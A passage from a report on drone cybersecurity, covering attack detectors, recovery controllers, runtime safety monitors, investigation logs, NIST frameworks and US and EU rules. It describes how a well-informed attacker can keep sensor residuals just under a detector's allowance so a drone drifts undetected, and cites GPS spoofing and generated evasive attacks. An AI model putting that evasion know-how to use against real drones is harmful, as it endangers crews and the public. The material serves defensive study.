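The running sum detects the drift of 0.5 metres per second that passed the outlier test, but only after the drone is about 32 metres out of place. It will usually miss the drift of 0.2 metres per second, because the residual from that drift is smaller than the allowance. The sum keeps falling back to zero and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of noise, which would normally take longer than a 40-minute battery lasts. Five minutes of this drift is enough to move the drone 60 metres, from one pole to the next.

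A smaller allowance would detect slower drifts but cause more false alarms. Raising the threshold as well would avoid the extra false alarms but delay every alarm. Engineers usually choose the threshold by running many simulations, according to *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) studied an attacker who knows everything about the detector and the latest readings. This attacker can cancel the noise and hold every residual exactly at the allowance, so the sum never grows. In the example above, this would move the drone at 0.36 metres per second for as long as the attacker wanted. To exploit the detector fully, the attacker would also need to know the sum's current value, which is hard to learn because the detector doesn't transmit it.

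Murguia and Ruths also compared how much lasting error such an attacker could cause under each kind of detector. For two sensor outputs and a false-alarm rate of 1 to 10%, their formula gives an error limit 1.5 to 2.1 times higher for the single-reading test than for the running sum. The formula assumes that errors die away by themselves, as in their simulated chemical reactor. A drone's position error doesn't die away, so neither detector puts a fixed limit on it.

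Dash and colleagues tried slow attacks on three drones and a ground rover that used a running-sum detector. The detector took about 15 to 18 seconds to detect attacks on GPS alone, but at most 3.3 seconds to detect attacks on every sensor. Hard manoeuvres can also trigger false alarms because they increase the residuals, as *QUADFormer* (2024) notes. A developer could raise the allowance during sharp turns, but an attacker could then wait for a turn before attacking.

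### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal flights. In a million flights:

- There are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- There are 999,900 normal flights, and the detector raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

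Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in 100, are real. Catching every attack would barely change that share. Cutting false alarms to 0.01% of normal flights would make about half the alarms real.

Nobody knows the true attack rate, and it varies by place. Near a site where someone regularly interferes with satellite signals, the rate might be one flight in 100, in which case half of the original detector's alarms would be real. An agency should therefore take an alarm there more seriously than the same alarm over farmland.

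The response to an alarm should also reflect the odds that the attack is real. If the drone landed immediately at every alarm, it would make about 100 unnecessary landings for each real attack, some of them probably more dangerous than the attack. Holding position for a few seconds while the software compares the camera with the satellite data causes little disruption. If a person then spends 10 minutes on each alarm, the agency spends about 17 hours per real attack. That may be worthwhile, but it is harder to keep that person checking the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first.

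### What intrusion detectors learn from

Much of the recent research involves training a model to recognise attacks from flight data or network traffic. A high score means little unless the test data resemble real flights and include attacks the model has not seen before.

| Data set | Where the data come from | Attacks or faults |
|---|---|---|
| UAV-SEAD | 1,396 real flights, just over 52 hours | Natural faults only |
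| DUDE-IDS | One custom-built drone, 100 to 120 minutes of flight | Staged attacks, including false GPS data and replayed commands |
| UAV_IDS | Real network traffic from three consumer drones | A wide range of network attacks |
| TLM | Simulated flights | Simulated faults |

Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) published the *UAV-SEAD* data set because most existing ones relied on faults added to simulated data. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) introduced DUDE-IDS. *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025) trained its detector on four data sets.

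The longest record of real flights in the table has no deliberate attacks, and the attacks on the custom-built drone fit within two hours. Two hours is also too short to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, because one that raised none in that time could still average 1.5 an hour. Fifty-two hours without a false alarm would lower that limit to about one every 17 hours, which is still far too many for a fleet that flies all day.

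Scores can also be too high because of how researchers divide their data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examined software that uses a radio signal to identify which of two drone models sent it. The score was 0.74 when pieces of the same recording appeared in both the training and test data. It fell to 0.46, no better than guessing, when the researchers kept each recording entirely in one set or the other. An intrusion detector can have the same problem if it learns to recognise a particular flight instead of an attack.

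New types of attack are even harder to detect. Panda and Guo (2025) write in *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* that conventional detectors often have trouble detecting them. They also trained a model to produce attacks that evade detection. A good test would be to leave one type of attack out of a detector's training data, then carry out that attack against a real drone on a windy day.

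A drone's computing power also limits which checks it can run. Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues suggest running light checks on the drone and heavier ones on the ground (*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*, 2026). The heavier checks would then depend on the command link, which an attacker may have jammed.

### Flying on without a suspect sensor

After an alarm, the drone has to determine which sensors to stop using. Dash and colleagues built a system called DeLorean that tracks errors in each quantity the drone measures, such as speed or heading, over several time steps and uses the pattern to identify the sensors responsible. It replaces their readings with estimates based on data stored before the attack and keeps using the other sensors.

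DeLorean needs stored data that the attack has not corrupted, so it keeps about 15 to 18 seconds of history, long enough for its detector to notice a slow attack before all the good data are gone.

The researchers compared it in simulation with two older approaches. PID-Piper corrects the drone's movements using a learned model of how it should behave. LQR-O ignores every sensor as soon as it detects an attack. The table shows the percentage of missions that succeeded.

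| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 (all) | 0 | 82 | 82 |

Ignoring every sensor can be dangerous. In a test, a real drone using LQR-O climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 when its GPS and accelerometers were attacked, because LQR-O had also stopped using the sensors that would have shown its true height. The drone later landed 15 metres from its target. Under similar attacks, a drone using DeLorean stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path.

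On the four real vehicles, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack and 80% of missions with all five under attack, and no vehicle crashed. In 20 simulated missions in a light wind, it wrongly identified an attack in one (5%), compared with three or four (15 to 20%) for simpler methods. With so few missions, the exact rates are uncertain. If attackers targeted one flight in 10,000, a 5% rate would still mean about 500 false alarms for each real attack.

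The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers changed the sensor readings in software instead of transmitting false signals, and they assumed a clear path and an attack-free start. In the tests they describe in detail, each attack lasted 20 to 30 seconds. Duration matters because position errors grow quickly without satellite positioning. A constant accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error (½*at*²) of 5 metres after 10 seconds and 180 metres after a minute. A drone that excludes GPS and has no other source of position therefore has little time to reach a safe place.

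*SpecGuard* (2024) reports that, across 10 simulated missions, this way of rebuilding the drone's state gave about a third of the mean squared error of either ordinary sensor fusion or a learned noise filter. Because that measure squares each error, the typical error was only about 40% lower.

An independent position source removes the time limit. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated the attack described earlier, shifting a whole group of drones together by up to 1 centimetre per second. When the drones had reference positions that the attacker could not shift, their position error stayed near 0.5 metres, while the error in their satellite positions grew to 3.6 metres. A power company could install such references around a substation, but probably not along every line.

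### Handing over to a simpler controller

Recovery can also protect against a controller that makes bad decisions. In a design called Simplex, a capable but unverified controller flies the drone most of the time. When the drone nears a safety limit, a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 and describes its later use in aircraft and spacecraft. Simplex suits learned software because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes, realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

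The monitor has to switch away from the main controller early enough for the drone to stop safely. *SOTER* (2018), a tool for programming such systems, makes the monitor switch if any command from the main controller could take the drone out of the safe area within two check periods. Suppose a drone has a top speed of 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and checks its position every 0.1 seconds. At top speed, it needs 10 metres to stop and travels 2 metres in two check periods, so the monitor should switch 12 metres from a wall.

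In tests of SOTER, a simulated drone flew for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. A safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the main controller flew the drone more than 96% of the time. On one short route, the drone took 10 seconds with the main controller alone but could hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds when SOTER switched between the two controllers, and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone.

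The simulated drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had signaled the switch to the safe controller, but the computer didn't run that controller in time. Given the 109 successes, about one handover in four failed. The developers think an operating system designed for strict timing would prevent these crashes, which is reasonable, but they had not tested it.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version for mobile robots. This version chooses among several verified controllers to suit the situation, which gives the main controller more room to act before the monitor takes over. It kept the robot safe both when the researchers introduced faults and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate another controller.

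### When the fallback has the same fault

When engineers verify a safe controller, they assume its inputs are correct. If both controllers and the monitor use the same state estimator, a false satellite position corrupts the input to all three, and the drone can hit a wall that they calculate to be 10 metres away.

SOTER's crashes had a different cause. Both controllers had to wait for the same computer. A separate small processor would avoid this but add weight and use more power. A rangefinder connected directly to the safe controller would protect against the false position, because it measures the distance to the wall without satellites.

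A second copy of the same software adds little protection against a programming error. *GURU* notes that faults common to every copy are the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants, so engineers there use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, because learned components often fail together. Different designs take more work to build and test, and they can still share a mistake if they are based on the same faulty specification.

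The preset responses to a lost link need the same scrutiny. Returning home usually depends on satellite navigation, so it is a poor fallback when the drone's satellite position is in doubt. Climbing away from the wires and holding height need only the barometer and motion sensors, but the wind will carry the drone sideways.

### Logs for the investigator

After the drone lands, an investigator may be able to work out why it turned, but only if the drone recorded the right data. The log should include the raw readings from each sensor, the residuals and any readings the state estimator rejected, because the estimator's final position combines good and bad readings. It should also record every order with its source, every change of flight mode, the commands to the motors and the version of each program and learned model. For learned perception, it should also include the camera images and the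 model's outputs and confidence scores.

| Cause of the turn | What the logs would probably show |
|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Satellite movement disagrees with the camera, and other receivers nearby may show the same error |
| Forged radio order | The drone received an order that the ground control station has no record of sending |
| Stolen login | Both logs contain the order, but the account's owner was off duty or the login came from an unfamiliar address |
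| Faulty compass | Heading disagrees with the gyroscopes, and the fault may recur in a test on the ground |
| Error in learned perception | Sensors and orders agree, and the model makes the same mistake when an engineer replays the images |

A printed pattern designed to fool the model would also produce the last result, so someone has to look at the images as well as replay them.

Storage is seldom a good reason to leave out flight data. Recording 50 numbers 100 times a second, at 4 bytes each, takes 48 megabytes for a 40-minute flight. Video at 5 megabits per second takes 1.5 gigabytes, so an agency might delete it sooner unless there was an alarm. An intruder could alter or erase the logs, so the drone should send a copy of the important entries to a separate server during the flight. The drone also needs a clock that doesn't depend on satellites, since false satellite signals can change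 its time as well as its position.

Investigators get better results when they look for a specific problem than when they search for anything odd. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) tested an AI log analyser on 50 logs from PX4 and ArduPilot, half of which contained a known flaw in the autopilot's logic. When given a specific suspected flaw to look for, the analyser found 19 of the 25 flawed logs and wrongly flagged three normal ones. Without that, it found 18 and wrongly flagged 11. These were software flaws, so the test doesn't show how well the analyser would recognise an attack.

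## Managing the risk in organisations and in law

Whoever runs a drone programme has to assign particular people to tasks such as keeping logs for investigators and charging spare controllers for outages, and check that the work is done. NIST publishes two general frameworks for doing this, and regulators in the United States and Europe are making, or proposing to make, some of the work compulsory.

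### The two NIST frameworks

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which NIST released in early 2024, lists results that an organisation should achieve, sorted into six functions. Govern covers who is responsible and how much risk the organisation will accept. Identify covers what equipment and data it has and what could go wrong with them. Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover range from securing accounts to restoring service after an attack. The organisation records which results it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then lists the work needed to close the gap. In slides on public safety drones, NIST suggests taking the details from other documents, such as FAA regulations and the security policy for criminal justice records.

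*How Federal Cyber Guidance Is Shaping the UAS/C-UAS Market* (Inside Unmanned Systems) applies the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework to drones. Govern means deciding where software may act and where it may only recommend. Map means describing each use of AI and what is at stake if the AI makes an error. Measure means testing the models in bad weather, in cluttered surroundings and under attack. Manage means planning how to monitor, roll back and retire the models, and investigating their failures as incidents.

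Neither framework prescribes controls for a particular vehicle, because NIST wrote both for every industry and technology. A rule about signing MAVLink messages, for example, would be useless to a hospital and wrong for a drone that uses another format. Sheh and colleagues point out that users must therefore understand an unfamiliar technology well enough to work out the details themselves. This is harder for AI, because most existing guidance concerns privacy, fairness and intellectual property in software that makes decisions or generates content, and gives little help with machines that can physically injure people.

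For specific controls, Sheh and colleagues point to another NIST document, SP 800-53, which lists hundreds of them in 20 families. They suggest assigning each control to a responsible person. In a small fire department, the same person could be responsible for hundreds of controls.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has two projects that could make the frameworks easier to apply, but neither has produced a final document for drones.

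*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is a preliminary draft based on the Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it also applies to AI built into other products, which would include a drone's vision model.

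NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026 and held three online sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes from the workshop, including consistent terms, worked examples and a profile that stays stable over time. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), so the project page has become NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. In November 2026 the page gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI Risk Management Framework, with the same four functions.

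In the other project, on public safety drones, Sheh and colleagues planned joint profiles for both frameworks and guidance on what to ask vendors. NIST's *CSAIRM February 2024 Workshop Outcomes* describes the team as still consulting users and experts in early 2025. The division's drone prize contests ended in 2025, according to the National Academies, and NIST's *Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* page now carries a notice that it is no longer updated. The notice gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the work has stopped. The joint profiles don't appear to have come out, so a small agency shouldn't wait for them.

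### Six risks in a small fire department

In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft for organisations of all sizes, Witte (2026) recommends keeping a risk register and passing its contents up to senior leaders. A register can be short. Suppose a fire department has four drones, one of them in a dock, and six pilots. A captain runs the programme part-time, and the city's IT manager helps when asked.

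| Asset | Failure | Control | Person responsible | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | The drone obeys a stranger | Signed or encrypted link with a random key for each drone | Captain, with the vendor's help | With the propellers off, a controller without the key tries to change a harmless setting and fails |
| Launch account | An intruder launches or diverts the drone | Physical security key, and removal of accounts when staff leave | City IT manager | A login with only a password fails, and so does a former employee's account |
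| Docked drone's position | The drone takes off with a false position | Comparison with the dock's surveyed location | Captain | With a wrong dock location entered on purpose, the drone refuses to launch |
| Crew at a chemical release | The drone loses its link and brings contamination back | Return point inside the decontamination area | Pilot on duty | In a drill, someone cuts the link and the drone lands inside the marked area |
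| Missing person | The detection model misses them | A person watches the video, and nobody ends a search on the model's word alone | Training officer | The crew searches for mannequins by day, at night and in smoke, and counts what the model and the viewer each miss |
| Whole fleet | A bad update stops all four drones | Trial on one drone, with the old version ready | Captain | The captain restores the old version and flies the drone |

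The first four rows come mainly from the Cybersecurity Framework, and the fifth from the Map and Measure functions of the AI framework. The last row belongs to both frameworks, because an update may contain ordinary code, a new vision model or both.

The test column matters most, because a written policy can describe a control that nobody switched on. But as with the cable images, a perfect score on a small test can hide errors. A model that finds all 30 mannequins could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, so the department should keep a person watching the video.

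A badly set control can also do harm. If the dock check allows an error of only 1 metre, ordinary satellite positioning error will often stop the drone from answering a call. A limit of 20 metres would rarely stop it and would still catch a large false shift in position.

### Finding the AI

The fire department has to know which parts of its system use AI before it can manage the risks. Sheh and colleagues suggest checking the system level by level, from motor control up to decisions about the whole mission. The result might look like this.

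| Function | Likely kind of software | Where it runs | What it can do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding position in wind | Mostly fixed equations | Aircraft | Move the aircraft |
| Avoiding obstacles | Learned vision model with fixed rules | Aircraft | Stop or change course |
| Finding people in thermal video | Learned model | Vendor's cloud | Draw a box on the screen |
| Choosing a route | Either kind | Vendor's cloud | Set the course |
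| Extracting an address from a call | Increasingly a learned model | Dispatch supplier | Send the drone to the wrong street |

The department can use the last column to decide where to start. Errors in route planning move the aircraft before anyone has seen them, whereas errors in the thermal model can mislead a person.

An inventory goes out of date as new features are added. Sheh and colleagues warn that these features often contain AI, especially those that arrive with an update and promise to adapt or optimise something. The captain should therefore check the inventory again after each major update.

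It should also include outside services. In 2020 an artist pulled a wagon of 99 phones slowly across a bridge, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. A ground robot that plans its route from such a map could take an unnecessary detour, even if its own software contains no AI.

Sheh and colleagues suggest imagining that a function nobody can explain is being done by an unknown, untrained person. A fire chief wouldn't let someone on their first day declare a burning building empty, so the model shouldn't be allowed to either. The analogy is imperfect, as they admit. A new recruit who isn't sure will usually ask, while a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

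Features that the department never uses belong in the inventory too. If a drone comes with face recognition switched off, residents may still object to it, and some legal duties may still apply.

### Questions for the vendor

At the February 2024 workshop, public safety staff, government representatives and researchers voted on what they most wanted to know about a drone system. In shortened form, their ten questions were:

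1. What can an outsider reach, who has tested it, and how soon will you tell us about a breach?
2. Where are our data, including error logs and temporary files, and who can decrypt or change them?
3. How can we tell when the AI is wrong, find out why and correct it?
4. What level of privacy did you choose, and how did you decide?
5. Does the AI run on the aircraft, the controller, our servers or a data centre elsewhere?
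6. What problems have other customers had, and what did they do?
7. Can the operator or an investigator see how confident the AI was?
8. What does the system do in a situation unlike its training, and can it recognise one?
9. Where do maps and positions come from, and what protects them from jamming and false data?
10. What happens in an outage or when the product is retired, and could one attack disable the backup as well?

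Sheh and colleagues caution that the list isn't complete and may reveal blind spots among the people who voted. It notably lacks questions about who holds the key that signs updates and who pays after an accident.

The captain should ask for evidence along with each answer. For the seventh question, a vendor might say that the thermal model reports its confidence. The captain can then ask how often the model is right when it reports 90%. If only 120 of 200 such detections were really people, the model was right 60% of the time, and the number on the screen will mislead the operator. If the vendor doesn't know, that is also informative, because it may have bought the model from someone else. The department can then limit what that model controls or choose another product.

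### Proposed US duties

In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Part 108 would cover operators and manufacturers, and Part 146 would cover companies that supply traffic data and similar services. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) sets out the proposed cybersecurity duties.

| | Operators | Data service providers | Manufacturers |
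|---|---|---|---|
| What they would have to do | Protect software, hardware and networks, limit staff access to what each job needs, prepare for attacks and review the policy yearly | Much the same, and also collect data on how well the policy works | Protect the aircraft's equipment, systems and networks from unauthorised electronic interference, including malware and supply-chain attacks |
| What they would have to report to the FAA | Loss of control of an aircraft, or unauthorised access to facilities, aircraft, networks or data | Unscheduled outages and unauthorised access | Any identified hazard in their models |
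| When or how | Within 96 hours of the incident | In a form the FAA accepts | Within 10 calendar days |
| Standard the FAA mentions | None in particular | ISO 27001, as one option | One with requirements like those of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |

The operators' deadline for reporting an incident starts when it happens, not when they discover it. If an intruder gets in on Monday morning and the captain finds out on Friday evening, the report is already late. Operators can't report an intrusion they don't know about, though the FAA may want to discourage them from ignoring signs of one. A deadline that starts at discovery, together with a duty to check the logs regularly, would be fairer.

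The duty to report is also broad, covering access to an operator's networks even when the intrusion doesn't affect flights. Read literally, it could require an operator to tell the aviation regulator about a stolen password for a records clerk's mailbox. Manufacturers would have to report any "identified hazard". The proposal doesn't define "hazard", and Crowell & Moring think the FAA could reasonably count cybersecurity incidents as hazards. Manufacturers' separate duty to protect the aircraft's systems doesn't cover jamming or physical attacks.

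None of this is law yet. The FAA sent the final version of its Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory office for review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the review was still under way on 3 December and that the FAA then missed Congress's 7 December deadline. The trade association AUVSI wants the final version to explain how operators who now fly under waivers will move to the new system. This move would affect many of the police and fire agencies with drones in docks.

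### European duties

Europe already has some binding rules, but they come from several laws with different gaps. Under the drone rules described in Wieczorek and Morier's *Securing the Skies*, drones in several EU product classes need a command link protected against interference and a tamper-resistant Remote ID module. Operators of riskier flights need procedures against unlawful interference. Drone traffic services need a full security management system, and governments must analyse security risks before they approve the airspace for such services.

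Three broader laws add to these rules.

| Law | Who has duties | What it leaves out | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation information-security rules (Part-IS) | Approved aircraft designers and manufacturers, airlines, air traffic services and drone traffic services | Ordinary drone operators, and drone makers without an aviation approval | October 2025 for designers and manufacturers, February 2026 for most others |
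| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and sellers of connected products | Products certified under EU aviation law, and those made only for defence or national security | Reporting of exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Suppliers and professional users of AI | Military, defence and national security uses | Bans from February 2025, duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 |

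Part-IS requires an organisation to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety and to report serious incidents. It applies to a company that supplies drones with traffic data, but usually not to a power company that flies them. EU aviation law excludes police and firefighting flights unless a member state chooses to include them, so national rules matter more for police and fire services.

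The Cyber Resilience Act will probably change ordinary drones the most. It covers small drones that no aviation authority has certified, as it does other connected products. Manufacturers will have to set secure defaults, list software components and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A company would find it hard to defend selling a finished drone with an open command link. Volunteers who publish autopilot code without selling it are largely exempt, so the duty falls on the company that builds a product from their code. PX4's developers argue for the same division of responsibility.

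The AI Act regulates drones mainly by how they are used, and largely leaves the details of aircraft design to future aviation rules. It bans police from using real-time face recognition to identify people in public, including from drones, with narrow exceptions. Other remote face recognition counts as high-risk. It is less clear whether a model that looks for cracked insulators also counts as high-risk, as a safety component of the electricity supply.

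### Results or fixed requirements

The two NIST frameworks and the Part 108 proposal mostly state the results to achieve and leave the method open, which suits a field where the right method varies. For example, a rule requiring codes sent by phone would lock out operators when the mobile network fails. A rule requiring MAVLink signing would add little security to a link whose encrypted radio already authenticates every message.

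But Crowell & Moring warn that this flexibility leaves risky room for interpretation. A vendor and a regulator may disagree about what "protected" means, and the argument may come only after an accident. A part-time captain also needs instructions they can follow without a security expert. Some of CISA's advice meets this need, such as removing the memory card before storing a drone and deleting flight data from the aircraft after copying it, and anyone can check whether a pilot has taken these steps.

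The best approach is probably to fix a few requirements for finished products and, for everything else, to specify only the result required. No drone sold to a public agency should accept unauthenticated commands or come with a shared default password, whatever its mission. How an agency should separate its networks and how its drones should respond to a lost link depend too much on local conditions for a single rule.

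### Cost for a small agency

Much of the work of managing risk is the same for a small fleet as for a large one. If two people each spend two hours on each of the six tests above, twice a year, the total is 48 hours a year. That is 12 hours per drone for a fleet of four but just over one hour per drone for a fleet of 40. The time needed for policies, vendor reviews and staff training is similarly higher per drone in a small fleet.

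Some controls cost little. Federal guidance described in Inside Unmanned Systems recommends downloading drone software on a separate computer that is not used for email or web browsing. An inexpensive laptop is enough. Agencies can also share work. If 20 fire departments fly the same model, one can question the vendor and pass the answers to the rest, although each still has to test its own accounts and settings.

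AI may reduce the paperwork. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes a NIST draft on using AI to analyse an organisation's position against the Cybersecurity Framework and prepare its profiles. That could help a captain who has never written a profile. It could also produce a polished policy that nobody in the department has read, and someone would still have to check whether the former employee's login works. The department should also be careful where it uploads a complete list of its weaknesses.

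### Certificates and repeated tests

A certificate saves each buyer from repeating the same investigation. An auditor can also check things an automated test can't, such as whether anyone is responsible for handling incidents. The US has the Blue and Green UAS lists, and the EU is developing a voluntary "Trusted Drone" label.

Products change after they are certified, which weakens the certificate. If a mistake is equally likely to appear at any time, it stays in place for an average of six months with a yearly inspection, or three and a half days with a weekly automatic test. Certification of the Romo vacuum, for example, did not reveal the error on DJI's servers, which a test with two accounts would have caught.

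Repeated tests find only the problems someone thought to test for, and they can give a false sense of coverage. An agency should therefore use certificates to narrow its choice of products, then run its own tests after installation and major updates.

### Operator, vendor or cloud provider

Suppose an intruder steals a login from the drone vendor's support desk and flies the fire department's drone into a pedestrian. The department chose to run the programme and may be the only party the pedestrian can name. The vendor gave its support staff access to the controls, and the cloud provider hosted the service and may hold the only complete logs. Duties to the FAA would not by themselves settle who must compensate the pedestrian.

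A sensible principle is to put most of the cost on whoever could have prevented the accident most easily. Here that is the vendor, which could have required a security key or blocked its support staff from flying customers' drones. If the accident had happened through a former firefighter's account that nobody had removed, the department would be mainly to blame. The cloud provider would be mainly to blame if it had mixed up two customers' permissions.

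The contract may divide the cost differently. If it caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $50,000 and the pedestrian's injuries cost $1 million, the city or its insurer could have to pay the remaining $950,000. A small department has little power to renegotiate such a cap on its own, which is another reason to buy jointly.

The contract should at least set a deadline for the vendor to report a breach and specify who can see the logs. Under the proposed 96-hour rule, an operator couldn't report in time if its vendor could wait 30 days. Responsibility for AI failures is even less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

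### Whether any of this reduces incidents

Sheh and colleagues recommend the frameworks as a starting point, but they don't compare incidents at agencies that use them with incidents at agencies that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because it would need so many agencies. If one agency in 50 has a serious intrusion each year and a framework halves that rate, a one-year study would need about 2,300 agencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total, about 4,600, is nearly three times the 1,700 police users in CJTTEC's national estimate.

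Agencies that adopt a framework probably have more money and staff than those that don't, and that alone might reduce intrusions. They may also look harder for intruders and so find more, which would make the framework appear harmful.

Single controls are easier to study. In the experiments described earlier, checking broadcasts against a list of registered flights made simulated drones ignore every phantom, and painting over text stopped every attack that used printed notes. These results show that a control can block a particular attack in a test, which is weaker evidence than a drop in incidents in service would be.

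The reports in the Part 108 proposal could eventually supply better data if the FAA published them with the number of hours flown. Reported incidents would probably rise at first, simply because operators had started counting them.
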